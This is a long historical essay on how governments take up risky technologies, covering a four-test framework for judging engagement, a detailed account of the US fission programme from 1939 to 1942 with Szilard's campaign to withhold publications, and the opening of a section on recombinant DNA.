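# How governments have taken up risky new technologies, and what made their involvement effective or token

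## What counts as government engagement, and how to judge it

In February 1940 the United States government made its first grant for uranium research, giving $6,000 to Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. In January 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt approved a full programme to build an atomic bomb. By that spring the project had "plenty of money, but too little time", according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

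Government engagement with a technological risk means that officials inquire into it, fund work on it, make rules about it or negotiate over it, so both the small grant and the large programme count. Since 1939 governments have done this for nuclear fission, recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms), encryption and research on dangerous pathogens, among other things, and lately for artificial intelligence. They seldom start early. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* offers a reason: the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. This gives the people who want the technology an early advantage over the people it might hurt.

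By this definition, even a committee that meets twice and disbands counts as engagement, so we can't tell from the word alone whether anyone became safer.

### Three meanings of success

Saying that a government "succeeded" in dealing with a dangerous technology may mean that officials took up the issue, that they gained the means to act on it (such as money, staff or legal powers), or that the risk fell. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, draws a similar distinction between getting an issue onto the agenda, adopting a policy and achieving results, and warns that a government can do the first two without achieving results.

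Government paid attention to the early internet's security risks but did little else. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that compromised between 5 and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Prosecutors secured a conviction, but the weaknesses the program had exposed remained as the network became commercial (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*).

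Roosevelt approved research on uranium fission in October 1939 because, according to the Department of Energy, he thought the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone possess "extremely powerful bombs". Officials took up that risk and eventually gained enormous resources to act on it, which they used to build the bomb themselves. Whether this reduced the risk depends on which risk one means. Germany never got a monopoly on the bomb, but atomic weapons now existed, and within a few years the Soviet Union had its own, with the help of wartime espionage, as *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes in Issues in Science and Technology. Anyone who warns a government about a dangerous technology should consider that an official who believes the warning may well conclude that his own country needs the technology first.

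### Four tests

It may take decades to establish whether a risk fell, and it may never be possible. An observer can check four other things much sooner: whether the body in charge can compel developers or withhold something from them (authority); whether it has money, staff and expertise (capacity); whether it can find out for itself what is going on (information); and whether its decisions changed what developers did (consequence).

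The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has published a similar list. It assesses oversight in fields where unlikely accidents could have far-reaching effects, including nuclear safety and oil and gas. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) sets out five elements: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and enforcement authority. Most of these correspond fairly well to authority, capacity and information, with independence and transparency as safeguards against their misuse. None corresponds to consequence, so an agency could satisfy all five without changing what the laboratories under it do.

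A government body has real authority when it can order a developer to stop, or when it has leverage because it controls something developers need, such as grants, materials, licences or market access. Leverage does not require a special statute, since a funding agency can refuse to pay. Either power should be judged by whether it covers everyone who does the dangerous work. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* noted that two US policies on risky pathogen experiments applied only to federally funded research, so they did not cover companies spending their own money. Private researchers may follow a public funder's rules anyway, but then the government is relying on their goodwill.

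Budgets and staff lists help show a body's capacity. It is a good sign if the body has its own specialists and can spend its money without permission from another department or the developers. A body that lacks both can still look capable if its members are eminent. Recruitment can mislead too. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees US laboratories handling pathogens such as Ebola virus and anthrax, still had gaps in its workforce after hiring more experts and improving its training.

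Information-gathering is effective when officials can learn things that developers would rather not tell them. Inspections and independent measurements are signs that they can, but a large volume of industry reports is not, because companies choose what goes in them. Bommasani and colleagues describe how American tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. Vague rules can also leave officials uninformed, even when nobody is deceiving them. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services told its funding agencies to refer proposals for extra review if they were "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use pathogens with enhanced potential to cause a pandemic. GAO found that the department had no standard for interpreting that phrase, and so could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it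 should.

Consequence is the hardest test to apply. It requires evidence that a laboratory abandoned an experiment, or that engineers altered a reactor design, because of a government decision. Meetings, principles and signatures are not evidence of this kind. Under the 2017 framework, reviewers gave funding agencies a nonbinding recommendation, and they had looked at only three proposals by the time of GAO's audit, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Few laboratories may have wanted to do such work, or researchers may have dropped their riskiest plans because they expected a refusal, an effect of the rule that the files would not show. To tell which, one would have to ask the researchers or compare their plans before and after the framework took effect.

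Engagement is effective if it passes all four tests. A committee, statement or scheme that fails the test of consequence is token. Some cases fit neither description, such as an advisory group with no powers whose advice every laboratory happens to follow. Effective engagement can still leave the danger unchanged if officials alter developers' conduct in ways that do little to prevent the harm.

### Dual use and regulatory capture

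Many of these technologies are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge, and often the same equipment, serves beneficial and harmful ends. The American uranium committee's first report, in November 1939, mentioned both atomic power and an atomic bomb, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Officials cannot ban such work outright without giving up the benefit. Gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new abilities, includes experiments that make viruses spread more easily between mammals. Its purpose is usually to prepare for pandemics, and GAO credits research of this general type with contributing to influenza vaccines. Dual use also gives governments mixed motives, since the state that is supposed to restrain a technology may be its most eager customer.

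Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because regulators hire from the industry for its expertise and hear from companies every week but rarely from the public. Capture is hard to detect because the agency keeps its statute and staff, so its authority and capacity look sound. The signs are that inspectors stop asking difficult questions and decisions stop imposing a burden on anyone.

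A conflict of interest differs from capture but makes it more likely. The two agencies that jointly run the Select Agent Program each own laboratories that the programme inspects. After GAO criticised this arrangement, they adopted a procedure in December 2017 under which each leads the inspections of the other's laboratories. Great Britain gives the equivalent job to an independent health and safety agency.

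### Collingridge's dilemma

Governments also have difficulty timing their control of a technology. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that while a technology is young and a government could still redirect it, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Harms emerge only as people build the technology into products, use it widely and adjust their lives to it. The same steps create firms, jobs and habits that depend on the technology, and people who defend them resist change.

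Good regulation is plainly possible, although the argument, taken literally, would rule it out. *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts the tension but argues that its strength varies widely from case to case. A new engine may emit a pollutant whose effects scientists already understand. Nuclear reactors are complicated, but they are few and competent organisations run them, so engineers can build in several layers of protection without being able to predict every failure. Where the risk comes from research itself, public funders can withhold money before any industry exists. The worst case is when scientists discover a new kind of harm from something already in wide use. In the 1970s, for example, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found that chlorofluorocarbons, then common industrial chemicals, could destroy the ozone layer.

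Governments sometimes fail to act even when information about a risk is available. A computing journal documented 339 computer-related crimes and discussed remedies in 1976, twelve years before Morris released his program, but policymakers did not use these findings.

Collingridge advised preparing for error. He favoured keeping several technical options open, avoiding reliance on any one, and choosing systems that people can correct cheaply. A network of many small plants, for example, is easier to change than a few large ones.

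### Policy windows and focusing events

Collingridge's dilemma concerns when officials could act well, while work that the American political scientist John Kingdon began in 1984 tries to explain when they act at all. Kingdon described three streams that run through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as something they should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

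The practical lesson is to have the proposal finished before a policy window opens. In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that attention can shift to a new problem suddenly, but policy may change dramatically only when policymakers are both willing and able to solve it. Signé explains that later scholars have divided the window in two, one for reaching the agenda and another for getting a decision. That fits the gap between officials taking up a risk and gaining the means to act on it. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge the complaint that researchers who apply multiple streams theory define its terms inconsistently. I also suspect most readers will find a window easier to recognise after a law has passed than before.

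A focusing event is a sudden accident, attack or demonstration that draws official attention to a risk. A standard example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Many disasters create no opportunity to change policy, according to DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) in *During Disaster*, and school shootings in the United States regularly draw attention but don't often change policy. They also caution that a new law doesn't prove officials learned something, because many such laws only send more money to existing programmes. Those who warned about fission in 1939, or about recombinant DNA in 1974, had no disaster to point to, so they had to persuade people by argument.

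### When the feared harm never comes

When officials act and no disaster follows, the rules may have worked, the danger may have been small, or everyone may have been lucky. Critics tend to conclude that the danger was small. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) describes one who cited the ozone warnings of the 1980s as an exaggeration, even though international controls on ozone-depleting chemicals helped prevent the predicted harm.

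Decades without a catastrophe do little to distinguish a serious danger from an imaginary one. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, there would still be about a 74% chance of none in thirty years (0.99^30).

Civil aviation and nuclear power produce many minor faults, which engineers can study to estimate how well the defences against major ones would hold. Scientists had much less evidence of this kind when they first had to decide whether to proceed with recombinant DNA. *Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that in such cases the risk assessment may have been more a ceremony than a sound basis for the decision, and that humanity may simply have gambled and won. Later research on the hazard and comparisons with places that had no rules can narrow the possibilities. Until such evidence arrives, an observer can say whether a government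 changed what developers did, but should be much more cautious about saying that it made anyone safer.

### The cases

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The table covers a somewhat different set of technologies and gives approximate dates for the main period of engagement.

| Technology or risk | Dates | Who raised the risk | Which body took it up |
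|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 1939–1942 | Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein, Alexander Sachs | US Uranium Committee, then wartime science agencies |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973–1979 | Paul Berg and other molecular biologists | US National Institutes of Health; Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| Nuclear power | From 1954 | Scientists inside and outside government, later public opponents | US Atomic Energy Commission, then Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
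| Encryption | 1990s | US intelligence and law-enforcement agencies | White House and export-control authorities |
| Nanomaterials | From 2004 | Scientific academies and toxicologists | British and US environmental agencies |
| Atomic weapons | From 1945 | Scientists from the bomb project | United Nations, later the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Biological weapons | From 1969 | Scientists and government advisers | White House, then disarmament negotiators in Geneva |
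| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974–1987 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland | National governments and the UN Environment Programme |
| Dangerous-pathogen research | From 2012 | Scientists and biosecurity advisers, after two bird-flu experiments | US Department of Health and Human Services |
| Artificial intelligence | 2023–2026 | Researchers and some developers | US federal and state governments, the European Union and others |

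## Getting a warning to officials who can act: nuclear fission, 1939–1942

Nuclear fission is the splitting of an atom's nucleus, which releases a great deal of energy. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in uranium in December 1938, and physicists elsewhere confirmed it within weeks. Fission begins when a neutron, one of the particles in the nucleus, strikes a uranium atom. In early 1939 nobody knew whether each fission also released enough new neutrons to split further atoms. If it did, the process could sustain itself in a chain reaction, which might be used to generate electricity or to destroy a city.

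Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and was more worried than almost anyone. Between 1939 and 1942, he and other refugee scientists tried to interest friendly governments in the possibility of a bomb and to keep the details from Germany.

### The Navy, Einstein and Sachs

In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for its officials to meet Enrico Fermi, the university's leading nuclear physicist. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official 1945 account, the Navy expressed interest and asked Fermi to keep it informed. Nothing else came of the meeting. The Army was no keener, and neither service offered any money, according to the Department of Energy.

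The officers are hard to blame, since they had no weapon to order and no date by which one might be ready. Fermi himself saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Still, asking for further news commits an official to nothing, and such a reply is probably best treated as a refusal.

Germany had stopped the sale of uranium from the Czech mines it now controlled, and Szilard inferred that it was working on a bomb. In July 1939 he and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, visited Albert Einstein at his summer cottage on Long Island. According to Stoff's *The “Einstein Letter”*, Szilard wanted Einstein to write to the Queen Mother of Belgium, because the Belgian Congo was rich in uranium.

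Einstein's letter went to President Roosevelt instead, on the advice of Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt well. It was ready in August, but war broke out in Europe and Sachs did not get to see the president until October. He insisted on presenting it in person so that Roosevelt would hear the argument rather than just receive another document. Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up" and told his aide, General Edwin Watson, that this required action, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The S-1 Committee* (2017).

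Szilard had neither a job nor a home at the time, so he needed Einstein's name and Sachs's access to the president. But Sachs held no office, so he could only bring the matter to Roosevelt. What happened next depended on whom Roosevelt asked to look into it.

### The Uranium Committee

Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium made up of Lyman Briggs, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy, which had both already shown little interest. The committee met on 21 October 1939 with Sachs, Szilard, Wigner and Edward Teller, a third Hungarian physicist.

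Five days later, in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, Szilard (1939) told Briggs that he and Fermi wanted to embed 10 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide in about 100 tonnes of graphite and see whether a chain reaction started. The graphite would slow the neutrons, making them better at splitting uranium, but the experiment would fail if the graphite absorbed too many of them. Nobody had measured the absorption well enough to know whether it would. Szilard priced the graphite at $33,000 to $53,000 and 20 tonnes of oxide at $100,000, and suggested that companies might lend both. He told Briggs that nobody needed to spend anything on the large experiment until the absorption measurement was done.

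Szilard mentioned a "potential threat" from uranium experiments in other countries, but he did not estimate how big a bomb would be, what it would cost or when anyone could have one. His account was honest, and the lack of estimates gave a cautious chairman good reason to wait.

In its report of 1 November, the committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The Army and Navy provided $6,000 in February 1940, and by November Columbia had spent only about $3,200 of it, on graphite and cadmium.

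When the committee met again in late April 1940, its members had two new reasons to hurry. Physicists had found that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, an isotope that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had reportedly turned to uranium research. Smyth records that the members generally favoured pushing harder but made no definite recommendation because they were waiting for the carbon result. It arrived within weeks and was good. In June a group of scientists Briggs had convened asked for $40,000 for measurements and about $100,000 for materials.

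*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) calls the committee "badly run" and "resource-poor". An observer at the time could have seen the trouble, because the committee ended each meeting by waiting for one more result and was not spending its small grant.

Before anyone acted on the June request, Roosevelt placed the uranium committee under the new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which Vannevar Bush had urged him to create to organise science for war. Bush dropped the two officers and added five scientists. The uranium researchers no longer depended on the Army and Navy for money, and Bush could speak to the president. In deference to the services, Bush also barred foreign-born scientists from membership. This excluded the people who had pressed hardest for the work, though some of them continued to advise informally.

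A risk's sponsor is an official who has access to the head of government or to a budget, and who takes responsibility for dealing with the risk. Bush had the access and the budget from June 1940, but he did not take responsibility for the bomb for another year. Columbia got its $40,000 in November 1940. By November 1941 the NDRC had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in all, while its radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars. Bush feared that the uranium work would produce only power, not a weapon. Ord lists Bush and Briggs among the people who held the programme back, whereas the Department of Energy calls Bush a forceful advocate. He seems to have held the programme back at first and advocated it later, after information from Britain changed his mind.

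### The British estimate

In 1939 most physicists who considered an atomic bomb thought it would need tons of uranium. Francis Perrin, who worked with the Paris group, published a figure of 44 tons for the critical mass (the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction), or 13 tons inside a shell that reflected neutrons back. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, said that making a bomb would mean turning the United States into "one huge factory".

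Around February 1940 Otto Frisch, a refugee physicist in Britain, asked his fellow refugee Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235. Peierls had already published a theory of critical mass for such a material. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* explains that he had put no numbers into his formulae because the measurements were too rough. He and Frisch now did so, and estimated a critical mass of "something like a pound or two".

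In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls told the British government that such a bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They added that no shelter would give effective protection on a large scale. They argued that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a British one, so production should start as soon as possible. An official with no training in physics could follow the whole argument. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds that their estimate of the critical mass was far too low but judges the analysis fundamentally sound.

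That spring the British government set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to find out whether a bomb was possible. In July 1941 they reported that it was. They thought existing aircraft could carry the weapon and urged every effort to produce it. The table compares their estimates, taken from Ord and from the text of the report held by the Nuclear Museum, to what the Americans later achieved with uranium-235.

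| | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | United States, by 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in each bomb | 10 kg | 64 kg, of which 80% was uranium-235 |
| Explosive energy | About 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons |
| Cost of the plant | About £5 million ($20 million) | At least $870 million |
| Output | Three bombs a month | One bomb every two months |
| Ready | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 | August 1945 |

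The size estimates were good enough for planning, since a bomb several times heavier would still fit in an aircraft. The cost estimate was too low by a factor of more than forty. A more accurate figure might have stopped the project in 1941, although the whole American programme eventually cost about what the country spent on the war in nine days. People preparing a warning can learn from the MAUD Committee, which persuaded people with rough numbers, whereas Szilard, who was more careful, had offered none.

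### From Briggs's safe to the president

The MAUD findings reached the United States by more than one route. Briggs received copies and locked them in his safe without showing them to his committee. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, discovered this when he flew over in August 1941 to ask why nobody had replied. He went to Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist at Berkeley, who took up the cause. In September, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who led a review of the uranium work for the National Academy of Sciences, talked to James Conant, Bush's deputy. Conant had wanted to shelve the project until after the war. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes his new view that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first."

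Bush and Conant had already seen a draft of the report in July, so the copy locked in Briggs's safe does not fully explain the delay. According to Atomic Archive, the draft came from the NDRC's London office a few days after a lukewarm review from the Academy had disappointed Bush. Historians differ on how much Oliphant added. Smyth mentions his visit only as an example of many informal discussions and leaves out the safe, but he had served on the committee under Briggs and was writing for the government. *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014) treats the visit as part of the decisive push. The draft probably made Bush willing to act, and Lawrence and Compton probably made it hard for him to delay. A warning sent only to a committee's chairman can stop there, so it is worth sending it to several people and having one of its authors follow up.

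On 9 October 1941, without waiting for the Academy's next review, Bush briefed Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace on the British findings, the likely cost, the time needed and the uncertainties. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but not to begin production without further permission. The president promised money from a special source and limited discussion of policy to six people: himself, Wallace, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff, Bush and Conant.

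Compton's committee reported on 6 November. National Academy of Sciences (1941) explains that the inquiry was made because explosive fission might become "the predominant factor in military action" within a few years. Compton and his colleagues had not seen the British report, so their answer was an independent check. They put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and the cost of separating enough of it at $50–100 million. The highest mass was fifty times the lowest, but industry might be able to produce even 100 kilograms. The cost estimate was again much too low, since even $100 million was only about a ninth of the actual cost.

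Bush forwarded the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. Roosevelt returned it on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK" and the advice that Bush "had best keep this in [his] own safe", according to the Department of Energy.

### The committee and the programme on the four tests

By then Bush had reorganised the work under his direct supervision. The four tests suit bodies that oversee outside developers. Here the government was paying the developers itself, but the tests still show how much had changed in under two years.

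| Test | Uranium Committee, early 1940 | Bush's programme, December 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Weak: could only recommend, while the Army and Navy held the money | Substantial: could contract for research and development, but needed the president's approval for production |
| Capacity | Weak: three members and $6,000 | Strong: three leading scientists as programme chiefs, an engineering board and large contracts |
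| Information | Weak: relied on what Szilard, Fermi and Sachs brought in | Strong: three Academy reviews, the British findings and a visit to British laboratories |
| Consequence | Slight: bought materials for experiments Columbia already wanted to do | Strong: directed research at several universities towards a bomb |

The early committee was very nearly token, but not quite, because its money probably bought the graphite for the carbon measurement, which proved important. Bush's programme passes all four tests, so it counts as effective engagement.

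The estimate of the bomb's size was the most important change. Bush had had access to Roosevelt since June 1940, and in June 1941 he also gained the authority to develop new weapons when the president put him in charge of a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Neither did much for uranium until officials had a numerical estimate of how big a bomb would be. Then the budget grew quickly. On 18 December 1941 the programme gave Lawrence $400,000 for one line of research, more than the NDRC had approved for all sixteen of its uranium projects by November.

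Ord dates the government's major commitment to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project received top priority. By his count, the government spent about $15 million in the three years before and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after.

### How much the war explains

The war made it easier to get government support for fission research. It gave Roosevelt a reason to listen to Sachs, and Bush a reason to create the NDRC. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, nobody was likely to refuse money for a weapon that Germany might also be building. A peacetime Congress would probably not have paid for the project based on the 1941 estimates.

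War does not explain the timing of the expansion very well. The uranium work moved slowly through the first two years of war in Europe, and Bush got Roosevelt's agreement to expand it two months before Pearl Harbor. The agency overseeing that work was willing to spend millions on the radar laboratory in the same period, because it expected radar to work.

Other countries at war did much less, as Ord describes. Germany had an official programme from 1939 and Japan had about 100 researchers by 1941, but neither made a commitment on the American scale. War can also divert effort from a distant possibility. After Germany invaded in 1941, the Soviet government gave uranium research a much lower priority because it needed its scientists for more urgent work. Most likely, war determined how much the United States was prepared to spend, while the British estimate and the people who delivered it determined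 when the American effort began.

### What the officials took up

The officials took up the possibility of building a weapon, but none of the bodies described above had the task of asking how to limit such weapons. Roosevelt reserved policy for his small group, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy. Bohr's appeals for international control came later in the war.

The scientists who gave the warning mostly wanted the Allies to build a bomb before Germany did. Frisch later explained that some German physicists had very probably had the same idea and were working on it. Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew at the time. The German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, and Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known they would fail.

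### Szilard's campaign to withhold papers

The only attempt to limit the danger in these years came from the physicists themselves, who tried to withhold results while continuing their experiments. Biologists working on recombinant DNA went further in 1974 and paused some of their experiments.

In 1935, before the discovery of fission, Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that scientists share dangerous results only within Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", a dilemma that Collingridge described forty-five years later. Szilard also patented the chain reaction and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but this had little effect.

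*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, recounts that in January 1939, after the discovery of fission, Szilard asked Fermi to keep the subject quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down something he thought would probably never happen, and Szilard by assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the strongest French group, that American physicists might later propose a halt to publication and would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

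A chain reaction depended on the number of neutrons per fission, which was still unpublished. Szilard and Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay Columbia's own papers. Their friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris to propose a wider scheme. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish credit for being first, but journals would delay printing them while trusted laboratories exchanged manuscripts. Leading British physicists, a rival American group in Washington, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, agreed. Bohr doubted that it would work but went along.

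Joliot refused. He replied in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news agency had already reported similar results. Szilard explained that the agency had confused two different effects, but Joliot cabled back that he would publish. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he wanted to be first, partly because he needed money to develop nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible promoters were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded him. When Szilard approached Roosevelt, he made sure to use Einstein's name, but he had nobody comparable to vouch for him in Paris.

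The French paper of 22 April 1939 put the number of neutrons released per fission at between three and four (the true value is about 2.5). It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and physicists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the war office. Szilard had tried to prevent publication, but it alerted more governments than the approach to the US Navy had.

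Szilard next asked Briggs's committee to organise secrecy, and suggested a fund to compensate young physicists whose careers would suffer if they could not publish. The committee did nothing. At its meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves, and over the next few months they did. Szilard held back his paper on reactors. Fermi had lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the carbon measurement secret, and Pegram then made the same request. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that reactors could make a new element that would undergo fission. This element, plutonium, offered an easier route to a bomb.

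In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists that described the first step towards plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had by then begun asking journal editors to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. His committee, attached to the National Research Council, read the papers by post and decided which to withhold. Authors would eventually get credit, with the original dates. Within weeks this voluntary arrangement covered all American work on fission. Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he belonged to the scientific establishment, but also because France was collapsing. Lawrence told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the idea.

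Withholding the carbon result may have mattered. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on graphite and came to depend instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that Fermi's figure could have corrected the error. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published an accurate value in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice.

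Breit's committee could hide what fission papers contained, but outsiders could still notice that the papers were missing. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists saw that papers on fission had become scarce in the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that a bomb was a serious possibility, and pressed Moscow harder. The names of prominent American scientists had also begun to vanish from the journals, and Ord is unsure whether the Americans had any realistic way to avoid this.

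### Grace and Ord on Szilard

Katja Grace studied Szilard in detail for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. She thinks his efforts probably slowed the German project, averaging over the ways events might have gone, but that this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. She also finds that the Uranium Committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein likewise doubts that the Einstein letter was necessary, and notes that Roosevelt had heard about fission before receiving it.

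Ord gives Szilard more credit. In his view, Szilard did more than anyone to get the US government involved, and his persistence had made him known for worrying about secrecy, which is why Turner asked him whether to publish his paper. But Ord is less sure about the atomic scientists as a group, whose efforts he describes as "not obviously creating good effects overall". Their technical work helped the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner, because spies passed so much of it on.

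Hatz's (2025) review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, presents Ord as more sceptical of secrecy than Grace. They disagree less than this suggests, since Grace was mainly judging the attempt to keep papers out of journals in 1939 and 1940, while Ord's scepticism rests largely on later espionage. The papers Szilard kept out of print are probably better evidence of his influence than his letter to Roosevelt, since the British programme might have prompted the US government to act without the letter.

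Restraint by journals could not prevent espionage. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet agent working as private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. The Soviet government had it at about the same time as the American scientists, and perhaps slightly earlier.

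## Pausing research and writing the first rules: recombinant DNA, 1973–1979

DNA carries a cell's genetic information, and a gene is a stretch of it that usually holds the instructions for making one protein. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and put them into another of a completely different kind. They used restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that cut DNA at particular places. One of these, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA cut with it can be joined.

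A typical experiment began with a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium carries outside its chromosome. The biologist opened the loop with an enzyme and mixed it with DNA from another organism, such as a frog, cut in the same way. Some loops closed again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The biologist then put these loops into bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which copied the frog DNA every time they divided. Biologists call the plasmid the vector and the bacterium the host, and a virus can also serve as the vector. The foreign DNA amounted to less than one part in a thousand of the bacterium's own, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

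The choice of host worried people because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, where it can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a laboratory strain acquired a gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance, or DNA from a tumour virus, it might infect a laboratory worker and spread.

Nobody knew of a dangerous organism created by the technique, and there was reason to expect that most altered bacteria would die out. Bacteria that carry foreign genes usually grow more slowly. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives the example of a new strain that makes up 90% of a population but grows 10% more slowly than its natural competitor. The strain would fall to one in a million of the population within 207 generations, or less than nine days if each generation took an hour. Genes for antibiotic resistance are an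 exception, because they help bacteria survive wherever people use the drug.

### Berg's tumour-virus experiment

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, and planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Several million people had received early polio vaccine contaminated with the virus, but researchers had found no change in their cancer rates.

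That June Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that he was about to put tumour-virus genes into a bacterium that lives in people. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Berg consulted other scientists and in the autumn postponed the part of the experiment that used *E. coli*. (Donald Fredrickson later became director of the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main US funder of biomedical research.)

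Berg also organised a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, which about 100 scientists attended in January 1973 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They found no evidence that any of the viruses they discussed had caused cancer in people. Some worried about the cost of precautions. Francis Black of Yale argued that controlling cancer might justify five or ten deaths. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the people who died might have had nothing to do with the research.

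Berg's decision to give up his tumour-virus experiment applied only to his own laboratory. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn two years later that other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same type of experiment.

### The Gordon Conference and the Berg letter

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), spoke at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal annual meeting in New Hampshire. He reported that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the enzyme EcoRI to join two plasmids, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. Two younger researchers asked the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The chairs set aside about half an hour on the last morning. Those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee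 on the hazards. They also voted to publish the request.

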